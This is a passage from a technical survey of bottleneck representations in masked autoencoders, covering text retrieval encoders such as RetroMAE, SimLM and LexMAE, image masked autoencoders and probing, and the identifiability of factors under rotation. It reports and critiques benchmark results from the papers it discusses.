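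The original BERT had a second task that involved [CLS], judging whether two stretches of text were consecutive. Two later models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, have no such task. *SIMLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared the three. On a benchmark of language understanding, BERT scored 80.5, RoBERTa 88.1 and ELECTRA 89.4. The order was reversed on search with one vector per passage, where they scored 33.7, 33.1 and 31.9, so better language modelling evidently doesn't make the vector a better summary.

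Most of the work on masked autoencoders with a single text vector comes from dense retrieval, the task of finding the passages whose embeddings are most similar to a query's. The standard test, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages and real queries from the Bing search engine. Its usual metric is MRR@10. The score for each query is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if that passage ranks below tenth. These scores are averaged over all queries and, here, multiplied by 100.

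Before testing, researchers normally discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder on labelled pairs of queries and passages. Plain BERT scores from 31 to 36 depending on how they fine-tune it, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

### One sentence through RetroMAE

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RetroMAE*, gave the [CLS] vector a job by adding a small second network that needs it to restore the text. Their example is "Norwegian forest cat is a breed of domestic cat originating in northern Europe". Counting each of the 13 words as one token and writing □ for a hidden one, the encoder might receive:

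> Norwegian □ cat is a □ of domestic cat □ in northern □

Here training hides four words from the encoder, or about 30% (the usual range is 15–30%). The encoder has 12 layers, like BERT, and predicts the four missing words in the ordinary way, which gives the first loss, $L_{enc}$. It then passes its [CLS] vector h, a list of 768 numbers, to the decoder.

The decoder gets the same sentence with a different and much heavier mask, which hides 50–70% of the words:

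> □ □ □ is a □ of □ cat □ in □ □

Its full input is the row

$$[\,h,\; e_1+p_1,\; \ldots,\; e_{13}+p_{13}\,],$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of word i, or of the mask symbol if the word is hidden, and $p_i$ marks its position. A single transformer layer then predicts the eight missing words. The second loss is its total surprise,

$$L_{dec} = -\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid h, \text{visible words}),$$

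and training minimizes $L_{enc} + L_{dec}$.

The words visible to the decoder suggest a sentence about some kind of cat but give little evidence for *Norwegian*. Suppose the decoder gives that word a probability of 1/1,024 without the vector and 1/4 with it. The word's surprisal falls from 10 bits to 2, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder to make such reductions more common. *Europe* is harder because both masks hide it. The encoder can't copy it into the vector, so it has to infer the word from *Norwegian* and *northern* and encode that guess.

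The vector h is a bottleneck in the sense that the encoder can help the decoder only through it, so training encourages the encoder to put information there. This sense is unusual because the vector's width hardly limits a single sentence, and the decoder gets some of the words directly, so h serves as a summary only of the hidden ones.

With this basic decoder, only the hidden words contribute to $L_{dec}$, and the decoder predicts them all from the same few visible ones. Xiao and colleagues' "enhanced decoding" predicts every word, each from its own context. The decoder takes two inputs: a row of queries, $h + p_i$ for each position $i$, which contains no words, and a row of contexts, $h$ followed by $e_i + p_i$ for every word, with nothing hidden. An attention mask lets each query attend to $h$ and a random sample of the other words, but never to the word at its own position. The prediction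 for *Norwegian* might use $h$, *breed* and *northern*, while the one for *Europe* uses $h$, *is* and *domestic*. This works only with a one-layer decoder, because in a second layer information about a word could reach its own position through a neighbour that had already attended to it.

After the same fine-tuning, BERT scored 31.7 on MS MARCO, while Xiao and colleagues' model scored 34.6 with basic decoding and 35.5 with enhanced decoding. Basic decoding scored highest (35.1) when the decoder's mask hid 70% of the words, and scored 34.4 at both 15% and 90%. Hiding 90% of the encoder's input lowered the enhanced decoding score to 33.7, presumably because too little text remained for the encoder to summarize the whole.

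### Why the decoder has to be weak

A decoder that predicts words well from their neighbours relies less on the vector. Optimus, an autoencoder from 2020, joined a BERT encoder to GPT-2, a complete language model that reconstructed the text from left to right. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it for search, it scored 24.4, against 31.0 for BERT. Its vectors for unrelated long texts also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

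To explain the failure, they split the decoder's expected loss at each word into a KL divergence and an entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{dec}] = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\, D\big[P(X_t\mid X_{<t},h)\,\|\,Q(X_t\mid X_{<t},h)\big] + H(X_t\mid X_{<t},h)\Big).$$

Here $X_t$ is the word at position t, $X_{<t}$ are the words before it, P is the true distribution and Q is the decoder's. A low loss does not show that h is informative. A large enough decoder can make the divergence small whatever h contains, and late in a long text the entropy is low even if h is useless, because the earlier words make the next one easy to predict.

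A strong decoder still has a reason to use the vector. If its predictions were perfect, the loss would be H(X|h) = H(X) − I(X;h), and each extra bit of information about the text in the vector would lower the loss by one bit. If the decoder ignores the vector, there must be another cause. Optimus had a variational loss, and a rate penalty at full weight can cancel exactly this gain, as in the earlier account of collapse. Even without a penalty, a decoder probably learns common word patterns long before it learns to interpret a vector from an encoder that is still changing.

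The decoder's strength also affects which facts are worth encoding. Suppose a strong decoder has read the cat sentence up to *northern* and gives *Europe* a probability of 1/2. The vector can save at most 1 bit on that word. A decoder that sees only *in northern* might give *Europe* 1/16, so the vector could save up to 4 bits. Neither decoder has any context for the first word, *Norwegian*, so the vector is equally useful to both. Training with a strong left-to-right decoder therefore rewards the encoder mainly for encoding the opening of a text. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this. When their decoder could attend to all earlier words, its internal vectors resembled the [CLS] vector at the start of a text and then quickly diverged. When it could attend only to the previous two words, the resemblance stayed level throughout.

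Their own model, SEED-Encoder, uses that short attention span and a three-layer decoder. They trained it and a BERT model from scratch on the same text for the same number of steps. SEED-Encoder scored 32.9 and BERT scored 32.0. With only a tenth of the labelled queries, SEED-Encoder reached 31.8, close to BERT's score with all of them. Versions with a five-layer decoder and full attention did worse.

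Weakening the decoder further eventually stops helping. With a heavy mask, decoders of one, two and three layers scored 34.6, 34.5 and 34.4 in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, so depth hardly mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced every word of the decoder's input, leaving it only the vector, the score fell from 38.0 to 36.6. They also trained a plain autoencoder, whose encoder saw the complete text and whose decoder again had only the vector. It scored 32.8, below the 33.7 of BERT with no extra training. This is the purest bottleneck in the comparison and the closest to the running example of a passage restored from one vector. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the low score is that the encoder only had to memorize its input and learned nothing about how words depend on their context.

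### What Condenser and SimLM change

Condenser, which Gao and Callan introduced in 2021, predicts masked tokens from a late layer's [CLS] vector and an earlier layer's vectors for all other positions. A few extra layers combine these vectors. Much of the information about the text can therefore bypass the [CLS] vector, which only needs to add what the earlier layer's vectors lack.

In SimLM, Wang and colleagues removed the connections and changed the task. A small frozen language model fills each gap with a plausible guess, so the cat sentence might begin "Norwegian forest cat is a type of wild cat". The encoder and a two-layer decoder both have to predict the original word at every position, so they must also identify which words are wrong. The small model fills about 30% of positions in the encoder's input and 50% in the decoder's. Every position filled for the encoder is also filled for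 the decoder.

| Method | Decoder | What the decoder gets besides the vector | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Encoder | Three layers | Preceding words, with attention reaching back two | Every word, in order |
| Condenser | Extra layers on the encoder | Early-layer vectors for all positions | Hidden words |
| RetroMAE | One layer | Text with 50–70% of words hidden | Hidden words, or every word with enhanced decoding |
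| SimLM | Two layers | Text with about 50% of words resampled | Every word |

Wang and colleagues compared training tasks by starting from BERT each time, training on the MS MARCO passages and fine-tuning in the same way. Ordinary masking at a 30% rate scored 36.7 and Condenser 36.9. An encoder and decoder joined by the vector scored 37.7 with ordinary masking and 38.0 with SimLM's replaced words. Condenser's small advantage over ordinary masking is consistent with the suspicion that, because of its direct connections, little information has to pass through the vector.

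### The words in the vector

None of these scores reveals what the vector contains. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Drop your Decoder*, looked for words in it. BERT already has a matrix E with a row of 768 numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, and it uses this matrix to turn the output at a gap into a score for every possible word. No word is missing at [CLS], but the same calculation, $s = E h$, still gives a score for every entry. Ma and colleagues took the k entries with the highest scores and computed

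$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\,\text{top-}k \text{ entries} \cap T\,|}{|T|},$$

where T is the set of tokens in the text. The cat sentence has 12 different words, so if six of them were among the top 20 entries, coverage would be 50%.

Ma and colleagues plot average coverage for different values of k. Enhanced decoding raised it clearly above BERT's level, while further ordinary training and RetroMAE's basic decoding did not. They also list the top 20 entries for a passage about jail inmates and money. For BERT, 6 of the 20 occur in the passage, all of them function words or punctuation, such as *of* and *the*. After further ordinary training, 12 do, including *jail*, *bank* and *money*. The passage is evidently not typical, since ordinary training did not raise average coverage.

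Ma and colleagues then dropped the decoder and trained for coverage directly. Their bag-of-words objective adds to the usual gap-filling loss a penalty for giving low scores to the words of the text:

$$L = L_{enc} + \mathrm{CE}(E h,\, T),$$

where CE is a cross-entropy with every token in T as a correct answer. The order of the words plays no part, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" set the same target. In the passage about inmates, 19 of the top 20 entries now occur in the text, including *account*, *inmates* and *atm*. The objective needs no new parameters, and training handled 266 texts a second compared with 86 for enhanced decoding, which spent much of its time preparing attention masks. On MS MARCO it scored 40.1, against 39.3 for enhanced decoding.

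High coverage means that the words of a text can be recovered from its vector in a fairly strong sense, because the recovery uses a matrix BERT already had, not one trained on labelled examples that it could have memorized. The matrix recovers only which words are present, not how they relate, such as who bit whom. The vector's components are also neither separated nor nameable, since more than 30,000 word directions share 768 numbers and no single number stands for a word. The bag-of-words model has high coverage because it was trained to produce it.

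It is less clear whether coverage explains better search. Basic decoding raised the search score from 37.3 with ordinary training to 37.7, but did not raise coverage. The bag-of-words result suggests that putting words into the vector does help, but Ma and colleagues offer the connection as a hypothesis. A firmer test would be to remove a word's direction from the vector and see which searches fail.

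### A summary made of weighted words

In LexMAE, the bottleneck consists of words. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *LEXMAE*, have the encoder score every vocabulary entry at every position of a text. They keep each entry's highest score and turn these into weights $a_w$ that add up to 1. The decoder then receives

$$b = \sum_w a_w e_w,$$

the weighted average of the word embeddings, in place of the [CLS] vector. The encoder can help a two-layer decoder fill its gaps only by choosing which words to weight. To stop training from taking a short cut through the embeddings, the researchers block this path from changing them.

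After fine-tuning, the model represents each text as a list of word weights, most of them zero. To score a query against a passage, the search system multiplies each word's weight in the query by its weight in the passage and adds up the products. If *norwegian* has weight 1.5 in the query and 2 in the passage, it adds 3 to the score, and setting either weight to zero lowers the score by exactly 3. Each component therefore corresponds to a word, and the search system uses it to match texts on that word.

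Shen and colleagues shortened the list for each passage to its heaviest entries and repeated the search:

| Entries kept per passage | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24.0 |
| 16 | 36.0 |
| 32 | 40.0 |
| 128 | 42.3 |
| All | 42.6 |

SimLM's dense vector scored 41.1 at the same stage of fine-tuning, and BM25, a standard keyword method, scored 18.5. A person can read 32 weighted words in a few seconds, and in this test those words scored nearly as well as a vector of 768 unlabelled numbers. The word labels still need checking, because the encoder can give weight to words that the passage doesn't contain, such as synonyms, and a weight on *bank* may in practice track something broader than banks. A list of words also shows little about how they relate to one another. Still, this is good evidence that a readable summary need not be much worse than an unreadable one, at least for matching texts by subject.

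### How much of the gain comes from the bottleneck

RetroMAE's training also gives a model much more practice at predicting masked words. To separate this effect from the decoder's, Ma and colleagues gave BERT the same kind of extra training without a decoder. The first column shows results after training on Wikipedia and books, and the second after training on the MS MARCO passages themselves.

| Training after BERT | General text | MS MARCO text |
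|---|---|---|
| None | 36.05 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary masking | 37.33 | 39.2 |
| Vector with basic decoding | 37.72 | 39.3 |
| Vector with left-to-right decoding | 37.06 | 39.7 |
| Vector with enhanced decoding | 38.12 | 39.3 |
| Bag of words | – | 40.1 |

On general text, ordinary masking accounts for 1.28 of the 2.07 points that enhanced decoding gained, or 62%. On MS MARCO text, it accounts for nearly all of the gain. The bottleneck's share on general text is statistically significant, but Ma and colleagues used the enhanced-decoding model as its makers had released it, so its training may have differed in ways other than the bottleneck. In Wang and colleagues' better-matched comparison, ordinary masking gained 3.0 points over BERT, and adding the vector and decoder gained another 1.0. Lu and colleagues found a difference of 0.9 when they trained both models from scratch. The bottleneck's benefit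 of about one point seems real, but it is the smaller part of the gain that such papers report over plain BERT.

Shen and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from the bottleneck in their ablation. Their model scored 38.5 with the connection between encoder and decoder cut, 38.6 with an ordinary [CLS] vector, and 39.3 with the weighted words. The dense vector's gain of 0.1 points is equivalent to moving seven of MS MARCO's 6,980 test queries from no relevant result to a relevant result in first place, and these were single runs, so the dense vector had no detectable effect. However, the researchers fine-tuned every version to represent texts by word weights. That test can't measure the dense vector's full value, and it favors the weighted words because pre-training and search then use the same format.

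The training losses in this ablation show that the [CLS] vector helped the decoder fill gaps more than the weighted words did, so it provided more usable information about the text. But the model trained with weighted words was better at search. The amount of information a decoder can get from a representation is evidently a poor guide to how well the encoder will do another task in another format.

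### Bottleneck tokens in 2026

The methods described so far date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly use encoders of BERT's size, about 110 million parameters. *Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a different standard method for systems that search text, images and video together. Researchers take a large model that generates text from left to right, use its output at the last token as the embedding, and fine-tune the model on matching pairs. This training rewards embeddings that match the right items, but it gives no word-by-word signal about what to store, which is much the same problem that BERT's [CLS] vector had.

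Sun and colleagues append four trainable tokens to the input and use the average of their final outputs as the embedding. In training, the text to be matched follows these tokens. For example, the input might be a photograph with the question "What is she holding?", and the text might be "an umbrella". The model predicts this answer one token at a time, but an attention mask prevents the answer tokens from attending directly to the photograph or the question, so information about them has to pass through the four tokens, as with gist tokens. The system drops the prediction task after training, so a search takes only about 1% longer.

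The answer tokens attend to the four tokens in every layer, which can carry much more information than one averaged vector, so the mask doesn't make the embedding the bottleneck. Each layer attends to the outputs of the layer before, so the prediction task uses almost nothing from the final outputs that make up the embedding. If attention works here as in an ordinary transformer, predicting the answer trains the embedding mostly indirectly, by improving the layers beneath it.

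On a benchmark of 78 datasets, the method raised the average score of a model with 2.2 billion parameters from 55.4 to 59.0. The largest gain was on questions about videos, from 34.4 to 47.0. Removing parts of the method one at a time gave these averages:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| Without the attention mask | 57.9 |
| Without the prediction task | 57.6 |
| Last-token embedding instead of the four tokens | 56.1 |

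Sun and colleagues argue that the mask and the prediction task reinforce each other, because using a last-token embedding loses 2.9 points, more than the 1.1 and 1.4 lost by removing each alone. But that version also lacks the four dedicated tokens, which could account for the difference. A simpler reading is that, starting from the last-token version, the dedicated tokens add 1.5 points, predicting the answer adds 0.3, and the mask, which forces the prediction through the tokens, adds 1.1. Over half of the gain therefore needs no bottleneck, as with BERT.

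The score rose from 57.2 with one token to 59.0 with four, then fell to 58.0 with 32. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker pressure to compress. The model averages the tokens, so the embedding has the same width in every case and the test varies only the bottleneck used in training. The full method took 38% more computing time to train than the baseline. All the experiments use one model of one size. RzenEmbed-V1, a model of the same size trained partly on proprietary data, scored 64.4, a larger gain over the baseline than the bottleneck tokens gave.

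## Masked autoencoding of images

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted BERT's training task to images. Their model has an encoder, a mask and a small decoder, as RetroMAE does, but it lacks RetroMAE's single summary vector. Its decoder instead receives a separate vector for every image patch that the encoder processed.

### Restoring an image from a quarter of its patches

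The encoder is a vision transformer with one vector for each of an image's 196 patches (16 × 16 pixels each).

1. The program picks 147 of the 196 patches at random (75%) and removes them.
2. The encoder processes the remaining 49. It receives no mask symbols for the missing patches.
3. The decoder receives a row of 196 vectors. The 49 encoded patches are in their original places, and copies of one learned "mask" vector fill the gaps. Each vector also carries a marker for its position.
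4. The decoder predicts the 768 colour values of each patch. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches.

After training, researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder complete images. In the main experiments, the encoder had 24 layers and used vectors of 1,024 numbers. The decoder had 8 layers, used vectors of 512 numbers, and needed about 9% as much computation per patch.

BERT hides only about 15% of its tokens. Hiding so little of an image would often make the task too easy, because neighbouring patches are so alike that a model can fill a small gap by extending lines and colours. Hiding most of the image removes this shortcut. Across the masking ratios that He and colleagues tried, a linear probe for the object in the image scored between 54.6% and 73.5%, and did best when about 75% of the patches were hidden. When the visible patches formed a regular grid, the restored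 images were sharper but the probe scored only 66.0%, so good reconstructions don't guarantee a good encoder.

Masking restricts the encoder's input but does not restrict its output. The 49 visible patches contain 37,632 colour values, or about 301,000 bits at 8 bits each. The decoder receives 49 × 512 = 25,088 numbers about these patches, which could hold about 401,000 bits at 16 bits each. The encoder can therefore, in principle, pass on every visible pixel, and it does not have to summarise the image in a single vector.

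### What a linear probe misses

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear probe on the frozen encoder reached 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning, which also adjusts the encoder's weights, reached 84.9%. Because fine-tuning can create features that weren't there before, the higher figure doesn't show how much information the frozen representation held. The same network trained on the labels from scratch reached 82.5%.

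Partial fine-tuning reveals more about what the encoder learned in pretraining. He et al. froze the first 23 layers and trained only the last layer and the classifier, which gave 81.0% accuracy. Training just the MLP in that layer gave 79.1%. This amounts to probing the output of the 23rd layer with a slightly stronger probe that starts from pretrained weights. The frozen layers therefore contain much of the information about the object's class in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

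The choice of reader can even change which encoder scores higher. MoCo v3 trains an encoder to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of one image. It beat the masked autoencoder under a linear probe, by 77.6% to 75.8% in the longest training runs, but lost whenever at least one layer was fine-tuned. Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that linear separability shouldn't be the only measure of quality. That is fair if the aim is a good classifier, but the linear score is more relevant to someone who wants to read the representation with simple tools.

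### Why a deeper decoder helps

The number of layers in the decoder made a large difference to the linear probe and almost none to fine-tuning:

| Decoder layers | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Kaiming He and colleagues explain this by how the encoder and decoder share the work. Some part of the model has to turn general information about the scene into exact colours. If the decoder has only one layer, the last layers of the encoder have to do much of this conversion, and their output fills up with pixel detail. A deeper decoder can do the conversion instead, which leaves the encoder's output more abstract. Fine-tuning hides the difference because it can repurpose the encoder's last layers. If this is right, a probe on some earlier layer of the encoder trained with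 a one-layer decoder should do nearly as well as the 73.5% in the table, which would be easy to check.

With text, a weak decoder worked better because a strong one could predict hidden words from the visible words it received directly. The image decoder gets all its information about a particular image from the encoder's output, so extra layers can't make that output unnecessary. A weak text decoder and a deep image decoder both leave the encoder with the more useful share of the work.

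### Information spread over the patches

The linear probe has another handicap because it reads only the [CLS] token's vector and, as with BERT, training never directly requires that token to hold a summary.

Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, measured where the [cls] token gets its information. In masked autoencoders, the token attended mostly to itself and spread the rest of its attention almost evenly over the 196 patches, with entropy close to the maximum of about 5.27 nats. In encoders trained like MoCo v3, it concentrated on fewer patches in the later layers.

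They then replaced the [CLS] vector with a weighted average of the patch vectors. A linear function gives each patch a score t, and the weights are

$$s_i = \frac{e^{t(z_i)}}{\sum_j e^{t(z_j)}}, \qquad z_{\text{image}} = \sum_i s_i z_i.$$

With two patches that score 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The scoring function trains together with the classifier while the encoder stays frozen, and for vectors of 768 numbers it adds only 769 parameters. The results on ImageNet were:

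| Encoder | Plain average | [CLS] vector | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, base size | 65.8% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 73.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| SimMIM, another pixel predictor | 54.3% | 51.5% | 62.8% |
| MoCo v3, base size | 71.1% | 75.1% | 75.1% |

The gain was larger on tasks where small details matter. The base-size masked autoencoder improved from 45.8% to 65.9% on a set of bird species and from 31.8% to 58.8% on car models. The weighted average is no wider than the [CLS] vector, so width does not explain the gain. MoCo v3 gained nothing over its [CLS] vector, which suggests that the masked autoencoder's improvement comes from better selection of patches, not just from a more flexible probe.

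Poor selection explains only part of the gap between probing and fine-tuning. Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned a base-size encoder to 83.6% accuracy. The weighted average closes about a quarter of the gap between the probe's 67.8% and that result. Closing the rest requires a nonlinear probe or changes to the encoder.

### From early layers to late ones

In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the patch vectors within each image. They found that the vectors group by texture and colour much more distinctly in a masked autoencoder than in MoCo or in a vision transformer trained on labels. The variance of the similarity between pairs of patches was 0.075 in the masked autoencoder, 0.003 in MoCo and 0.012 in the vision transformer. When they split each image's patches into two groups, the groups were already distinct very early in the masked autoencoder's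 training.

They also describe the [CLS] token as practically a random vector because training doesn't update it. That can't be quite right, since a probe on it picks the correct one of 1,000 classes 67.8% of the time. From their own measurements, the token seems to be a rough average of the patches that training didn't refine. Its attention followed each patch's similarity to the average patch, and its probing score is close to that of a plain average.

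In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) passed 100 photographs from ten classes through a 12-layer encoder and plotted each layer's vectors in two dimensions. The classes overlapped in the early layers and separated into clusters from about the ninth or tenth, although the encoder had never received a label. The clusters appeared in the [CLS] vectors, the averaged patch vectors and the vectors of single patches, so one patch of fur may carry information about the whole animal. The sample is very small and such plots can exaggerate clusters, so the exact layer is uncertain.

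They also masked the same image in 100 random ways, leaving a different quarter visible each time, and compared the averages of the encoder's patch vectors. The averages all pointed in nearly the same direction, so they evidently reflect mostly what the quarters have in common.

### What masking selects

A simplified model shows why masking favours information that patches share. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, studied an encoder A and a decoder B that are both plain matrices. If the program hides each patch with probability m and scores the whole reconstruction, the expected loss is

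$$\|X-(1-m)XAB\|^2 + m(1-m)\,\|GAB\|^2,$$

where X holds the images and G depends only on correlations within patches. At m = 0 the second term vanishes and leaves an ordinary autoencoder, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The second term penalises reliance on what a patch says about itself.

Suppose an image has two patches that share a number s, such as the brightness of the lighting, with variance 1. Each patch also contains a private number, a or b, with variance 3, and all three numbers are independent. The encoder may pass on only one number. With nothing hidden, sending a removes 3 units of squared error, while sending s removes 2, one for each patch, so an ordinary autoencoder keeps a private detail. When each patch is hidden with probability m = 0.75, sending a removes 0.75 units on average and sending s removes 0.8. Sending s is better whenever m is above 2/3.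 If the loss counts only hidden patches, as in the model of He and colleagues, sending a never reduces the loss, because the error on a counts only when a is hidden from the encoder.

Bisulco and colleagues found that, on small photographs, higher masking ratios and larger patches made linear models use more distant pixels. A nonlinear model trained at 80% masking used local patterns early in training and broader ones later.

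Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, make a more ambitious argument. They assume that a hierarchy of hidden causes generates each image. Causes near the top, such as the kind of object, produce lower ones, such as texture, and these produce pixels. Pixels influence one another only through the causes. For any mask, they prove that there is a unique smallest set of causes c that accounts for everything the two parts of the image share:

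$$x_{\text{hidden}} = g_1(c, s_{\text{hidden}}), \qquad x_{\text{visible}} = g_2(c, s_{\text{visible}}),$$

where the private part s_hidden is independent of both c and s_visible. In a photograph of a dog, c might include the breed, and s_hidden the exact lie of the hairs in a hidden patch. A second theorem states that an ideal masked autoencoder recovers c.

The level of c in the hierarchy depends on the mask. If the program hides one small patch of fur, the nearest link between the patch and its surroundings is the local texture. If it hides nearly everything, the visible part shows too little of what the higher-level causes produce, and c again includes low-level causes. Intermediate masking should therefore produce abstract features. As this predicts, Kong and colleagues report that encoders trained at 90% masking resembled those trained at 10%.

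The assumptions are strong. Each step of the hierarchy has to be invertible, so that a cause can be computed from anything it directly produces. Any visible patch would then determine every cause above it, and a patch of brown fur would reveal the breed, but real patches are often ambiguous. The second theorem also assumes that the encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as c. The real model has no such bottleneck. Its output is much larger, with room for private details of the visible patches as well, and the results on decoder depth suggest that it does include such details.

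Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees recovery only up to a one-to-one mapping. This does not ensure that a linear probe could find the breed, let alone that a single component would represent it.

### One token for a whole scene

A robot's control network often takes one vector per camera image, so researchers have added the missing bottleneck. In *Token Bottleneck*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) take two frames from a video, up to about three seconds apart. The encoder processes the whole first frame and passes only its [CLS] output to the decoder. The decoder also receives about 20 of the 196 patches of the second frame and has to reconstruct the rest. As in RetroMAE, the few visible pieces serve as hints, and the remaining information has to come from the vector.

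For images, such a vector is a bottleneck even by nominal capacity. In the small encoder used for most of the tests, the vector has 384 numbers, or 6,144 bits at 16 bits each, while the raw frame takes up about 1.2 million bits.

To test the encoders, Kim and colleagues froze them and trained a small control network to imitate demonstrations of tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning a knob or opening a microwave. The encoders averaged 68.1% success over five tasks, compared with 44.1% for the best earlier method, CropMAE, and 26.1% for an ordinary masked autoencoder. A physical robot using the encoders opened a cabinet in 65% of trials, compared with 25% for the best alternative, though the number of trials was small. On tracking objects through video, which relies on the individual patches, the encoders beat the best earlier method, RSP, by only half a point (60.6 to 60.1).

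The most informative comparison is with SiamMAE, which also restores a later frame from an earlier one but lets the decoder attend to every patch of the earlier frame. It scored 30.4% with the same encoder size, video collection and number of training passes. This is close to a fair test of a bottleneck, but Token Bottleneck adds SiamMAE's loss to its own, so its training isn't purely a bottleneck. Also, if the control network used SiamMAE's [CLS] vector, it used a vector that was not trained as a summary. A trained weighted average of SiamMAE's patches, as in *Beyond [cls]*, would be a better baseline.

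In shorter training runs with a larger encoder, one bottleneck token gave 61.1%, two gave 41.8%, four gave 36.1% and eight gave 24.3%. Kim and colleagues take this as support for strict summarising. The drop is too steep for capacity to explain, since two tokens can hold everything that one can. Training may split the information between the tokens in a way that the control network can't easily recombine.

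Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token*, retested the released Token Bottleneck encoder and got an average of 66.6% on the kitchen tasks, so the original result holds up. Their own method, CroBo, uses a single frame and reached 71.7%. The encoder turns the whole view into one token, and the decoder restores a smaller crop of that view from the token and 10% of the crop's patches. The decoder therefore needs information about what is in the scene and where.

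The encoder improved as the decoder received fewer hints. In shorter runs, the average was 52.7% with 75% of the crop hidden from the decoder, 65.0% with 90% hidden, and 68.8% with 95% hidden. This is consistent with Kong and colleagues' warning about extreme masking, because the encoder here still receives the full view and the mask applies only to the decoder's hints.

Lee and colleagues also looked at what the token retains. In one computer-generated scene, two cyan spheres lay entirely within the hidden part of the crop, and the decoder restored them in the right places, so the information must have come from the token. But the decoder has eight layers, and a weaker network might not be able to extract the same information. The control network is better evidence that the token's content is easy to extract, because it has two hidden layers and learned each kitchen task from 25 demonstrations.

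The tokens for successive video frames also followed a straighter path than those of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, with an average turn between steps of 75° compared with 103°. In one video, a person walks right and then left, and the tokens moved back and forth along their main direction of variation as the person did. A direction that tracks position would be a readable feature, but a single chosen video is weak evidence that the tokens contain one. Linear probes for the position of named objects, followed by edits along the directions they find, would test whether they do.

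### Predicting representations instead of pixels

*Token Bottleneck* and CroBo reconstruct images. *NTR* (2026) applies a similar bottleneck to self-driving cars, but it reconstructs features from a second, "teacher" network. The route planner's only visual input is a few "scene tokens" per camera, and an extra training task restores the teacher's masked features from those tokens alone.

The argument for using a network's outputs as targets instead of pixels is that a pixel loss counts every detail, including the exact grain of a road surface, whether or not it matters. A network that produces the targets can leave such details out, but it can also leave out too much. If it gave every patch the same vector, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so these methods need some safeguard against this failure, which is called collapse.

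I-JEPA and CAPI are two image models that predict representations of hidden patches. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues included both in their tests:

| Encoder | Target | ImageNet, plain average | ImageNet, weighted average | Bird species, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, base size | Pixels | 65.8% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Masked autoencoder, large | Pixels | 73.0% | 77.4% | – |
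| CAPI, large | Representations | 76.2% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| Masked autoencoder, huge | Pixels | 73.8% | 78.1% | – |
| I-JEPA, huge | Representations | 77.7% | 79.2% | 59.9% |

Among models of equal size, predicting representations made the object's class easier to read from the features than predicting pixels did. For I-JEPA, however, the advantage shrank from 3.9 points to 1.1 with a better way of combining the patches. I-JEPA also did worse on bird species than a much smaller masked autoencoder, as would be expected if its targets had dropped fine detail. CAPI did well on both object classes and bird species, so predicting representations doesn't inevitably lose that detail. The models differ in more than their targets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the targets.

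In a cleaner comparison, He and colleagues changed their own model's prediction target from pixels rescaled within each patch to the somewhat more abstract codes of a separately trained image compressor. Accuracy barely changed after fine-tuning, from 85.4% to 85.3%, but fell from 73.9% to 71.6% with a linear probe. A more abstract target therefore doesn't by itself make a representation easier to read.

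CAPI also gained by far the most from weighting patches instead of averaging them equally. On bird species, the plain average of its patches scored 25.9% and the weighted average 79.7%. Predicting representations left the information as scattered across patches as predicting pixels does, because in both cases the decoder, or predictor, can draw on every visible patch.

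## Separate factors and named concepts

A bottleneck can force information about a whole text or image into one vector, but it doesn't determine which number in the vector stands for what. Reversible scrambling discards nothing, so for a code Z and any reversible recoding r, such as a rotation,

$$I(X;r(Z)) = I(X;Z), \qquad I(r(Z);Y) = I(Z;Y).$$

The information bottleneck objective contains only these two quantities, so it gives every recoding the same score. If one of the best codes gives each fact its own component, countless others that mix the facts score just as well.

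### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose a picture shows an object whose brightness $s_1$ and size $s_2$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. An encoder sends both with some Gaussian noise of variance 1/3:

$$z_1 = s_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = s_2 + \varepsilon_2.$$

By the formula for a noisy number, each component carries ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit, which makes 2 bits in total. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

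$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Together, $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ still carry 1 bit about brightness and 1 bit about size. But each component now mixes the two factors, so on its own it carries only 0.34 bits about each factor.

The rotated components are also independent of each other and have the same normal distribution as the original ones, so no statistic of the codes alone can show which version an encoder has learned. The earlier example of tense and number differs from this Gaussian case because mixing those factors made the components dependent. Whenever the sum was 0 or 2, the difference was 0.

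### Why some autoencoders separate factors anyway

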